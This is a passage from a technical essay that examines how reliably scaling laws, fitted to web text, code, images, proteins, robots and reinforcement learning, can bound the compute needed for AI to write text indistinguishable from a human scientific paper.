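To find the least favourable law, a forecaster has to know which other laws fit the data about as well, but published studies rarely report this. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, most of the surveyed papers do not report any meaningful check of their law. Of those that report the number of data points, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, whereas the 5,600-token example requires one with tens of trillions.

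The survey also refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data. When the optimiser started from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, it finished at nearly the same constants, but when it started from a full grid of initial guesses, it found a different law that fitted better. In the survey's experiments with its own models, using one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every model, instead of tuning it, changed the fitted law dramatically. Much of the survey's analysis concerns how best to divide compute between model size and text, rather than how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

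Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions vary among scaling laws that fit the same training runs well. They took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and a set from Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each by the standard method. They then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these laws by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The search may have missed more extreme laws, so the true ranges could be wider.

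Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard method's misfit was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible value, so many other laws could fit equally well. But better optimisation does not always remove the spread. On a small artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two laws whose misfits were within 1 percent of the lowest possible value but whose compute predictions differed by a factor of 75. They had designed that dataset to allow several good fits, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

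The formula is another source of uncertainty. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for limited model size and limited data. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a version that raises their sum to an additional fitted power. On a full grid of training runs, the two versions predicted the most distant held-out models about equally well. On a sparser selection from the same grid, the Chinchilla form's error was about six times as large. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

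### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs at fixed compute budgets used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The 5,600-token example extrapolates their law nine orders of magnitude past that level, or seven with the refitted constants. Tests of scaling laws have covered much smaller extrapolations, though the laws held up well in several of them.

The most impressive of them is Delphi, a set of language models from the open research project Marin. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the developers fitted a law to small models and registered a forecast for the largest one in advance. That model used 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the compute behind the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2 percent of the prediction. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a similar success with particle-collision data, where a law predicted five larger models to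 within 1 percent at up to 113 times the fitted compute.

Short tests can also miss differences that matter at larger scales. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares standard training with a method that enlarges the model partway through and gives a slightly steeper exponent. The paper fits its laws to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, and one model trained with eight times that compute had a slightly lower loss than predicted. Under these laws, the new method saves a factor of 1.6 in compute at 10^20 FLOP and 2.7 at 10^25. If the trend continued, the saving would be about fivefold at 3 × 10^30. The gap between two kinds of data with slightly different exponents would grow in the same way, and by much more if the exponents differed as widely as those in the table above.

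Delphi's accurate forecast is consistent with the wide ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, even though Delphi's smaller runs were one of their four datasets. Loss changes so slowly with compute that two scaling laws can predict nearly the same loss and still give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach it. These estimates differ even more near the loss floor, where an error of the same percentage of total loss is a larger share of the loss that can still be removed.

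With the refitted constants, an error of 0.2 percent in the total loss changes the compute estimate by about 11 percent at 10^23 FLOP. At the target for the 5,600-token paper, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of between two and three. A 1 percent error there is 0.018 nats, most of the 0.022 nats that the target allows. If models were consistently 1 percent worse than the law predicts, reaching the target would take about 25,000 times as much compute.

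## Scaling measurements on scientific text, mathematics and code

To run the Direct Approach on its own example, a forecaster needs a scaling law for full-length scientific papers. The laws fitted to web text, source code and artificial languages don't supply one. Source code is the best-measured substitute. Experts write both code and papers, and both have to stay consistent over thousands of tokens. OpenAI also published its own models' losses on source code in November 2026.

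### A law for source code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models only on code from public GitHub repositories. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each run used between 2 and 128 billion tokens. The researchers used the same architecture throughout and set each run's learning rate by a published rule, which avoids the distortion that *(Mis)Fitting* found when every model has the same learning rate. They then measured each model's loss on 6.3 million tokens of a company's private production code, after checking that none of it overlapped with the training data.

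Their fit of the Chinchilla formula is

L = 0.2193 + 534/N^0.485 + 76.1/D^0.298

The table compares it with the two versions of the law for web text. The last three rows follow from the constants.

| | Web text, Hoffmann and colleagues | Web text, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Code, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.485 |
| Exponent on data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.298 |
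| Irreducible loss E (nats) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| Largest compute tested (FLOP) | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| Reducible loss at 10^22 FLOP (nats) | 0.449 | 0.324 | 0.037 |
| Ceiling for 5,600 tokens (FLOP) | 3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^23 |

Code is much easier to predict than prose. The best of Luo and colleagues' models had a loss of 0.254 nats per token on code, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 78 percent. Chinchilla's predicted loss on web text is equivalent to a probability of about 14 percent. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to code's strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms.

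Increasing model size also helps more with code than with web text. Doubling the parameters removes 29 percent of the loss due to limited model size, compared with 21 percent for web text. Doubling the data removes only 19 percent of the loss due to limited data on code. Luo and colleagues suggest that a bigger model is better at combining basic constructs into complex algorithms, whereas extra data mostly repeats patterns the model has already learned.

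As a result, the best number of tokens per parameter for code rises with compute, while for web text it stays near 20. Under the fitted law, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model 2.4 times as large on 4.2 times as much code. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained three more models with 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP each.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss predicted by the Chinchilla form | Measured loss |
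|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 billion | 127 billion | 0.2657 | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.3 billion | 341 billion | 0.2623 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.3 billion | 567 billion | 0.2629 | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, as they had expected, but its loss was only 0.003 nats lower than that of the model with 20. By the fitted law, a developer who kept to the web-text ratio could make up that difference with about 1.6 times the compute. Code's greater need for data matters a great deal to a developer who has to find the code, and Luo and colleagues think it helps explain why most code models are small, but it matters much less for estimating a ceiling on compute.

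### The ceiling that the code law implies

If a developer always splits compute optimally, the code law reduces to

L − E ≈ 432/C^0.185

The 5,600-token example requires a reducible loss of 0.0218 nats. Reaching that loss on code takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.8 trillion tokens. This is less than a third of the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla and about 34 times that of the largest run in the study. The two web-text ceilings are five and seven orders of magnitude higher.

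This comparison gives some support to Barnett's argument that different kinds of data have similar exponents but different coefficients. Code's separate exponents for model size and data look quite different from those for web text, but they combine to give a compute exponent of 0.185, close to the 0.178 of the refitted web-text law. The coefficient accounts for nearly all of the difference between the ceilings, since code has only about a ninth as much reducible loss as web text at 10^22 FLOP.

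The comparison gives less support to Barnett's suggested correction of two orders of magnitude, because changing from web text to code lowered the ceiling by five. A web-text ceiling would still be valid for code, but a kind of text harder than web pages could raise the ceiling by as much.

The ceiling for code is doubtful because it depends on an irreducible loss that the experiment could not determine. Luo and colleagues also fitted the Farseer law, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. This law has an irreducible loss of zero, and it fitted the 117 runs slightly better than the Chinchilla form, with an average error of 0.82 percent against 1.03 percent. It was also more accurate on all three of the larger models. For the best of these, its error was about 0.1 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the Chinchilla form.

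The best model's reducible loss is 0.035 nats if the floor is 0.2193, which is already close to the target, but the full 0.254 nats if the floor is zero, which is nearly twelve times the target. Under the Chinchilla form, the total loss around the largest runs falls by about 7 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. If it continued to fall towards zero at that rate, reaching the target would take more than 30 further orders of magnitude of compute.

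The Farseer law cannot settle the question, because it breaks down when extrapolated that far. Its exponent on data shrinks as models grow, from 0.35 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.21 at 2.3 billion. At ten trillion parameters it is below 0.001, so adding data barely changes the predicted loss. The formula then predicts an absurdly low loss of about 0.02 nats for a model trained on only a billion tokens. Luo and colleagues say that they sought the best form of law for code, not universal constants, and that the values depend on their setup.

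A floor of exactly zero is unlikely, since programmers make choices that nobody could predict with certainty. But much smaller errors in the floor would also change the ceiling greatly. If the true entropy of the company's code is 0.20 nats instead of 0.2193, and models trained this way can get no lower than 0.2193, the ceiling rises from 2 × 10^23 to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

An error in that direction is plausible because the models were trained on public repositories but tested on private code. If the company's programmers write differently from the average GitHub contributor, some of the loss will remain no matter how much GitHub code a model is trained on. The fitted floor would then include this mismatch as well as the randomness of the code. The Direct Approach treats the whole floor as randomness, so it would underestimate how easily a judge could recognise the model's work.

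Code may also be easier to judge than prose, because a judge can run it. Compiling a program or running a simple test can reveal errors that a reader might miss. If compilers and tests reduced a judge's slowdown factor from 53 to 10, the ceiling for code would rise to about 10^27 FLOP. Reviewers of a scientific paper can sometimes check it in a similar way, by rerunning the analysis.

### Why the law changes with the data

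Luo and colleagues' result contradicts the suggestion by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best split of compute does not depend on the dataset. Both teams used code from GitHub, so the subject matter alone can't explain the disagreement. Differences in filtering, test data or curve fitting may be responsible.

Before the code study, *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) tested under more controlled conditions whether scaling laws depend on the dataset. Pandey generated artificial languages from probabilistic grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences with a probability attached to each rule, and changed the rules to vary the languages' complexity. The scaling laws changed with complexity, and the change could be predicted from how well gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, compressed the data. When the data was harder to compress, the best split of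 compute shifted towards more data and smaller models.

Artificial grammars are very different from real writing, and code does not seem to fit Pandey's rule. Compression programs exploit the kind of repetition that Luo and colleagues describe, so code should be easy to compress. By Pandey's rule, it should then favour larger models and less data, but Luo and colleagues found that it needs far more data than prose. One possible explanation is that gzip mainly detects short repeated strings, which models learn early. Large models are then left to learn the rare material, and compressibility may be a poor measure of how thinly that material is spread.

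Data quality is another possible explanation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in early 2024 that better training data shifted the best split of compute between model size and data towards larger models. Luo and colleagues' account of code fits this well. They think ordinary GitHub code carries little information per token, and they recommend training on a larger share of complex code rather than just adding more code.

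These findings have opposite implications for scientific papers. Pandey's rule calls for more data if papers are denser than web pages and harder to compress, but DeepSeek's finding calls for larger models if they are also of higher quality. Both results concern only how to divide a compute budget, which does little to determine the ceiling. Measures of compressibility and quality can't replace training models on papers and measuring their loss.

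### OpenAI's losses on its own code

AI companies have run far larger experiments than any of these, but they rarely publish the losses. An exception is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. OpenAI tests each base model on part of its internal codebase that it keeps out of training, and the post gives the results as log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

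GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking solutions to open problems in mathematics once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet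 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Under a fixed scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so a faster decline like this one means that the inputs changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation of the research. The published record doesn't separate these causes, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the drop came from using more compute and how much from using it better.

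In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve for the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measure on different data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

### Loss and ability

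Both curves are also relevant to the Direct Approach's use of loss to measure progress. Kaplan points out that a base model's loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of Kaplan's figures, which compare the losses of OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many ability tests.

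| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on the ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but the third-highest score. In a related puzzle that Techkoll describes, METR found no break in two ability indexes to match the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests in a note that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

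Reinforcement learning gave models new abilities without making them any better at imitating human text. This is evidence that transformative AI may need much less compute than the Direct Approach's upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu always allowed for routes that need less compute, so the finding does not make the bound wrong. But a forecaster who watches only the loss could miss the arrival of automated research.

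The reverse inference, from lower loss to greater ability, is plausible but hard to test. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the mathematical breakthroughs came with the model at 0.76, but doubts that they show a causal link, because everything about the models was improving at the same time. The record is also odd evidence about science, because OpenAI measured how well its models predict code and then looked at what they did with mathematical problems. The record does not include the models' losses on mathematical writing.

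### What a private curve supplies

OpenAI's record gives outside forecasters information that public experiments cannot. It covers models far beyond the scale of Luo and colleagues' runs, and the loss was still falling at the end. It also puts an upper limit on the entropy of OpenAI's code, which must be below the lowest loss any model has reached. The falling loss is evidence that progress in prediction has not stalled, although it nearly did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

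The record plots loss against release date, so it does not supply a scaling law, which relates loss to compute, model size and data. Even if OpenAI added those three quantities, the record would not be enough, because the company changed its algorithms and training data from one model to the next. To estimate a scaling exponent, researchers have to train a family of models by one recipe and vary only the scale.

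The irreducible loss, or floor, is also missing. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know this floor, which is the inherent entropy of the data, and expects small gains to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. The Direct Approach makes this idea exact, because halving the reducible loss (the loss above the floor) doubles the length of text over which a model can pass for a human. Suppose a future model reaches a loss of 0.70 and the judge has a slowdown of 53. The published losses are compatible with a floor of either 0.60 or 0.68. The model can pass for about 1,200 tokens if the floor is 0.60, and for about 6,100, more than the length of an average paper, if it is 0.68.

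Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the record may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some progress. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because there is little test data.

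Outsiders can't repeat the test because the code is private. Microsoft ran it with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the result is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, said that companies with different tokenizers might need to report bits per byte instead, which measures the loss against the length of the original text.

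Even two measurements of loss on code can differ widely. A 2.3-billion-parameter model in the study by Luo and colleagues had a loss of 0.254 on one company's code, while GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's. The lower loss does not make the small model the better programmer, because the tokenizers differ and one codebase may contain more boilerplate than the other. For the same reasons, a floor of 0.22 for the first company's code cannot be used to estimate the floor for OpenAI's, let alone for a chemistry paper.

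### What a law for papers would require

Mathematics has the same gap as the rest of science. Henighan and colleagues (2020) measured scaling on mathematics, but they used computer-generated exercises, which have little in common with research papers. The laws for web text and code don't cover legal or medical writing either. The ceilings for web text and code differ by five orders of magnitude or more, so a forecaster could get very different estimates for papers by treating them as web text or as a mixture of prose, formulas and code. The ceiling for papers may also lie outside that range.

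In OpenAI's post, Pachocki cautions that the code test is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Loss on one kind of text can misrepresent a model trained mostly on another, as with a model trained on the web and judged on science.

A usable scaling law would require a family of models that differ only in scale, tested on complete papers that none of them had seen. The papers would need to closely match those in the training data, so that a permanent mismatch was not counted as part of the floor. Each model would need a context window long enough for a whole paper, and the researchers would need to publish every loss so that others could check whether other laws fit equally well. Even then, the floor would be the hardest part to estimate, because an error of 0.02 nats is as large as the target.

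An AI company has the resources to do all of this. Luo and colleagues' experiments used about 13,600 GPU-days on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about two weeks on a cluster of 1,000 chips. A study of the same size on scientific papers would test whether the exponents for science resemble those for web text, at least over the range it covered. Its largest run would still fall more than six orders of magnitude short of 10^28 FLOP, and more than thirteen short of 10^35. The largest commercial models would narrow that gap but not close it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

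## Scaling measurements on images, biology, robots and reinforcement learning

Without a scaling law for scientific papers, a forecaster can look at how models scale on other kinds of data and assume that papers behave similarly. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that power laws fit many kinds of data, and Barnett later argued that the exponents are similar. They cited a single set of OpenAI experiments for both claims, which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

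### Exponents for images, video and mathematics

Henighan's team trained Transformers, the network design behind most language models, on web photographs, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems. They took their figures for language from GPT-3. They turned each photograph into a sequence by listing the red, green and blue values of every pixel in order, with one token per value. An image of 8 × 8 pixels becomes 192 tokens, and one of 32 × 32 becomes 3,072. For sharper images and video, a separate program first compressed each picture into 256 or 1,024 codes. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its loss has the same meaning as for text.

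For each kind of data, they fitted the lowest loss reached at each level of compute to

L = E + (C₀/C)^γ

where C₀ is a constant that sets the size of the reducible loss. The table gives the fitted floor and exponent. The last column uses their constants to calculate how much compute would bring the reducible loss down to 0.0218 nats per token, the target for the 5,600-token paper. It is accurate only to the order of magnitude, because the published exponents are rounded.

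| Data | Floor E (nats per token) | Exponent γ | Compute to reach the target (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Photographs, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1 × 10^28 |
| Photographs, 64 × 64 pixels, as 256 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Photographs, 64 × 64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 2 × 10^28 |
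| Caption followed by image | 1.93 | 0.15 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Image followed by caption | 1.97 | 0.16 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 7 × 10^24 |

The exponents that Henighan and colleagues called "nearly universal" are those for the best model size, which grows as compute to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 for every kind of data. The ceiling depends on the exponent for the loss, which they describe as dependent on the type of data. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the model-size exponent for text near 0.5, so some of the agreement around 0.7 may have come from the experiments' shared training method.

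The loss exponents run from 0.10 to 0.19, a narrow range for such different data, so Barnett's description is fair by that standard. But the Direct Approach needs more precision. An exponent gives the web-text ceiling to within a factor of ten only if it lies between about 0.138 and 0.174, and only five of the nine do. The compute in the last column spans nearly eight orders of magnitude. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes, contrary to Barnett, that exponents depend strongly on the task, while changes to a model's architecture mostly affect the coefficient.

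The three sets of uncompressed photographs contain the same kind of web image and differ only in resolution, so they allow a controlled test of borrowing a scaling law from simpler data. As the images gain detail, the exponent falls from 0.19 to 0.16 to 0.10. A forecaster who applied the law for 8 × 8 images to 32 × 32 ones would have set the upper bound seven orders of magnitude too low. Barnett's correction of two orders of magnitude would have left it five too low. The example is extreme, because an 8 × 8 picture is barely recognisable, while web text is a much less crude version of a scientific paper. But the direction of the error still matters, because an estimate that is too low cannot serve as an upper bound.

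Language belongs in the middle of the range, although its reported exponent of 0.048 makes it look like an outlier. That figure comes from a law with no floor, because Henighan's team could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language from the GPT-3 results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists similar values, around 0.05, from other fits to language models. Leaving out the floor lowers the fitted exponent, because part of the total loss never shrinks. Under the original Chinchilla law, the total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.054 around 10^20 FLOP, while the reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.154. An exponent from a fit without a floor can't go into the Direct Approach's formula.

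The regular curves appear for individual examples as well as in averages. Henighan's team measured the loss of models of different sizes on a thousand test images, and nearly every image they picked at random had its own smooth power law with a floor. They found the same pattern in a quick look at individual passages of text. This should encourage anyone who hopes to fit a scaling law to a narrow kind of writing, such as research papers.

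### What the fitted floor measures

On the smallest images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the fitted floor. Four nats spread over 192 tokens is 0.021 nats per token, almost exactly the Direct Approach's target for a paper. The power law held all the way down to this level, so on simple data, at least, it worked as close to the floor as Barnett and Besiroglu assume.

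Even there, the uncertainty in the irreducible loss is large compared with the target. A fit to compute gives 602 nats per image, and a fit to the amount of data gives 599. Henighan's team reasonably treated this as good agreement, but the difference is 0.016 nats per token, about 70 percent of the reducible loss that the target allows.

The mathematics problems can test whether the fitted floor measures randomness, because each problem has one correct solution and the entropy of the answers is therefore zero. The fitted floor is 0.14 nats in the compute law and 0.28 nats in the model-size law. Even the lower figure is more than six times the target. The floors are probably above zero partly because the test problems were harder than the training problems, and Henighan's team warned that one of their training settings may also have distorted the compute law. A forecaster who took the 0.14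 nats for randomness would consider a model nearly perfect while it was still getting answers wrong.

In the same experiments, models with equal loss on the training problems did about equally well on harder ones, whatever their size. Larger models did better on the harder problems only because their training loss was lower.

The separate laws for compute and data also contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. A model that sees each image once can't achieve a lower loss than one that has learned everything it can from the same images. Yet the loss predicted by the compute law falls faster than the loss predicted by the data law and eventually drops below it. At least one trend must break before they cross. Henighan's team suggested that the compute law would bend to follow the slower data law. If so, a straight extrapolation underestimates the compute needed, and an upper bound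 based on it could be too low. The Chinchilla formula avoids this contradiction because it includes model size and data together, though it was also fitted to losses far above the floor.

### Proteins, cells and materials

Outside language and images, many studies track an error rate or a score instead of the loss, which can greatly change the exponent. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports both loss and error rate for 12 image generators with 18 million to 2 billion parameters. Their average loss falls with an exponent of 0.16, while the share of tokens they predict wrongly falls with an exponent of 0.011, in a fit with no term for irreducible error.

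Proteins are the biological data most like text. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and a model can learn to predict the next letter. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes several studies in which the loss closely follows a power law. According to the review, these models still seem undertrained at points where a language model would have had enough data, so further scaling should help.

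*Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fits an explicit compute law to protein models. It compares a model that reads amino acids with two that read other kinds of token, using six training runs for each. For each kind of token, it takes the lowest losses reached at each level of compute and fits them to L = A·C^(−α), where L is loss and C is compute. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it implies that a large enough model could predict every protein with certainty. That is harmless for comparing three methods over a limited range, but the Direct Approach depends on how far the model is from the true distribution, which the formula leaves out.

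*The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, an essay by the venture capital firm Compound, is much less optimistic about biology. Drawing on nearly 80 papers, it estimates that making a model ten times larger improves performance by 32 percent in language and image generation, but by only 15 percent in robotics, biology and models that simulate environments. These figures are only a rough indication, because they average different measures of performance and Compound has invested in some of the companies it describes.

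The essay's explanation is more useful than its averages. Some protein and DNA models with 15 to 100 billion parameters have done worse than models with 30 to 100 million. Compound attributes this to the data. Public archives hold more than 36 petabytes of sequence data, but a widely used collection with near-duplicates removed has fewer than 70 million sequences. Models scaled beyond the size that suits this collection have not improved. This is compatible with the review's claim that protein models are undertrained, since a model can need more training even when the public data contains little new for it to learn.

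According to Compound, almost no model of whole cells has beaten simple statistical methods such as linear models. The measurements are noisy, and in many datasets over 90 percent of the entries are zero. Protein structure is the main exception. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, has only 93 million parameters, and Compound attributes its success to an unusually good dataset and to physical constraints that leave few possible shapes. AlphaFold did not have to imitate structural biologists at work, so it is an example of the methods that need less compute and make the Direct Approach's figure an upper bound.

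Chemistry and materials science have scaling studies too. Their models typically predict properties of an arrangement of atoms, such as its energy or the forces on the atoms. *Scaling Laws of Graph Neural Networks for Atomistic Materials Modeling* (2025) scaled such models to billions of parameters and terabytes of data, and found that accuracy improved with both. Other titles suggest some doubt, such as *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) and *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026). A "broken" law changes slope partway along the curve, so a forecaster who fitted only the part before the bend would extrapolate the wrong exponent.

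Even a perfect scaling law in these fields would not show whether a model could do a scientist's work. The examples in a protein database come from evolution, and the energies in a materials database come from measurement or calculation. A model that matched this data exactly would be an excellent tool, but it would not necessarily be able to choose an experiment or interpret a surprising result, because the data contains no record of anyone doing so.

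### Robots

Automating laboratory work would also require machines that handle objects. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive compute scaling law for such machines in *RoboJEPA*. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Each model predicts how a scene will change after the robot acts. To plan, it simulates many possible sequences of actions, and the robot follows the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

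The models work with features, which are lists of numbers that a separate, fixed network extracts from each camera image. The measure of quality is the average absolute difference between the predicted features and the real ones. The team fitted it to

L = A·C^(a − b·ln C) + E

Taking logarithms shows how this differs from an ordinary power law:

ln(L − E) = ln A + a·ln C − b·(ln C)²

On a logarithmic plot the slope is a − 2b·ln C. Each tenfold increase in compute changes the slope by 4.6b, so the law has no single exponent to compare with the one for web text. This more flexible formula did predict the error of models well beyond the range of the fit.

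Models with lower error also performed better on robot tasks. In a simulated kitchen, only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could plan tasks that involved moving objects. On real robots, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often opened the gripper and dropped it. However, the regular scaling depended on the fixed network, and Zholus and colleagues did not get predictable improvement with an earlier version of it.

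Their curve cannot be used in the Direct Approach's formula, even though it has a floor. The model gives a single prediction instead of a probability for each possible outcome, so a judge cannot calculate odds from it. The size of the error also depends on the units of the features. And the model learns how the world responds to a robot, not how a skilled person would act.

Other robot studies measure success directly. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) covers three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. In all three, the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of training examples. But as the task demands more precision, the logarithm of the number of examples needed rises linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the tolerance the task allows and c is a limit that depends on the task. The data requirement therefore grows faster than any power law as P approaches c, and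 a forecast that assumed a power law would badly underestimate the data needed for the most delicate work.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes three more studies with varied results. In one study of a handheld gripper, success in new places improved as a rough power law in the number of training environments and objects, but extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. The company Generalist AI found a power law in data using over 270,000 hours of manipulation, though its small models stopped improving. A third study used 500,000 hours of driving and found a power law in compute, with the best model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data. The survey warns that advice on how to divide a budget assumes that every unit of data is equally informative and that lower loss means a better model, and neither assumption is safe for robots.

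*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most robot scaling laws describe how a robot improves before deployment or within a single attempt at a task. They don't cover a robot that keeps learning new skills from experience on the job, as a technician does.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive and may never see a human do the task. For example, a program can learn Go entirely by playing against itself.

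Some of the early scaling results came from games. Barnett and Besiroglu cited a 2022 study by Neumann and Gros as evidence that power laws also hold in reinforcement learning, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) cites an earlier study of board games. In board games, the natural measure is how well a program plays against other programs. Results of this kind show how much compute a program needs to win, which would be only half of the test that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for chess and Go. The other half is the ceiling, which has to come from a second scaling law for how well models predict human experts' moves.

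*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on language models that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of +1 or −1. The team held back 1,000 problems and regularly measured the pass rate on them, with 16 attempts per problem.

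The pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, the team fitted this formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest part, and got A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. The curve closely matched the results from the next 50,000 GPU-hours.

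A power law fitted the same data much worse. It implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, whereas the real curve levelled off near 0.65. When the team left out more of the early training, the power law's limit dropped to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. At high compute, both formulas reduce to R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, but the power law failed because most of the data came from lower compute. A forecaster who fitted a power law to early data would have overestimated the limit by a third of the whole scale.

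The limit A depends on the training method and the model. This differs from the floor E of a language model's loss, which in principle depends on the data and can't be lowered by any training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that combines reinforcement learning with model size and the compute spent on earlier training.

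*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and finds that both fit the measured range almost perfectly. But the simpler law has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict pass rates above 100 percent. Extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, and those in coding and planning were noisier. The Direct Approach extrapolates its law much further, by seven to nine orders of magnitude.

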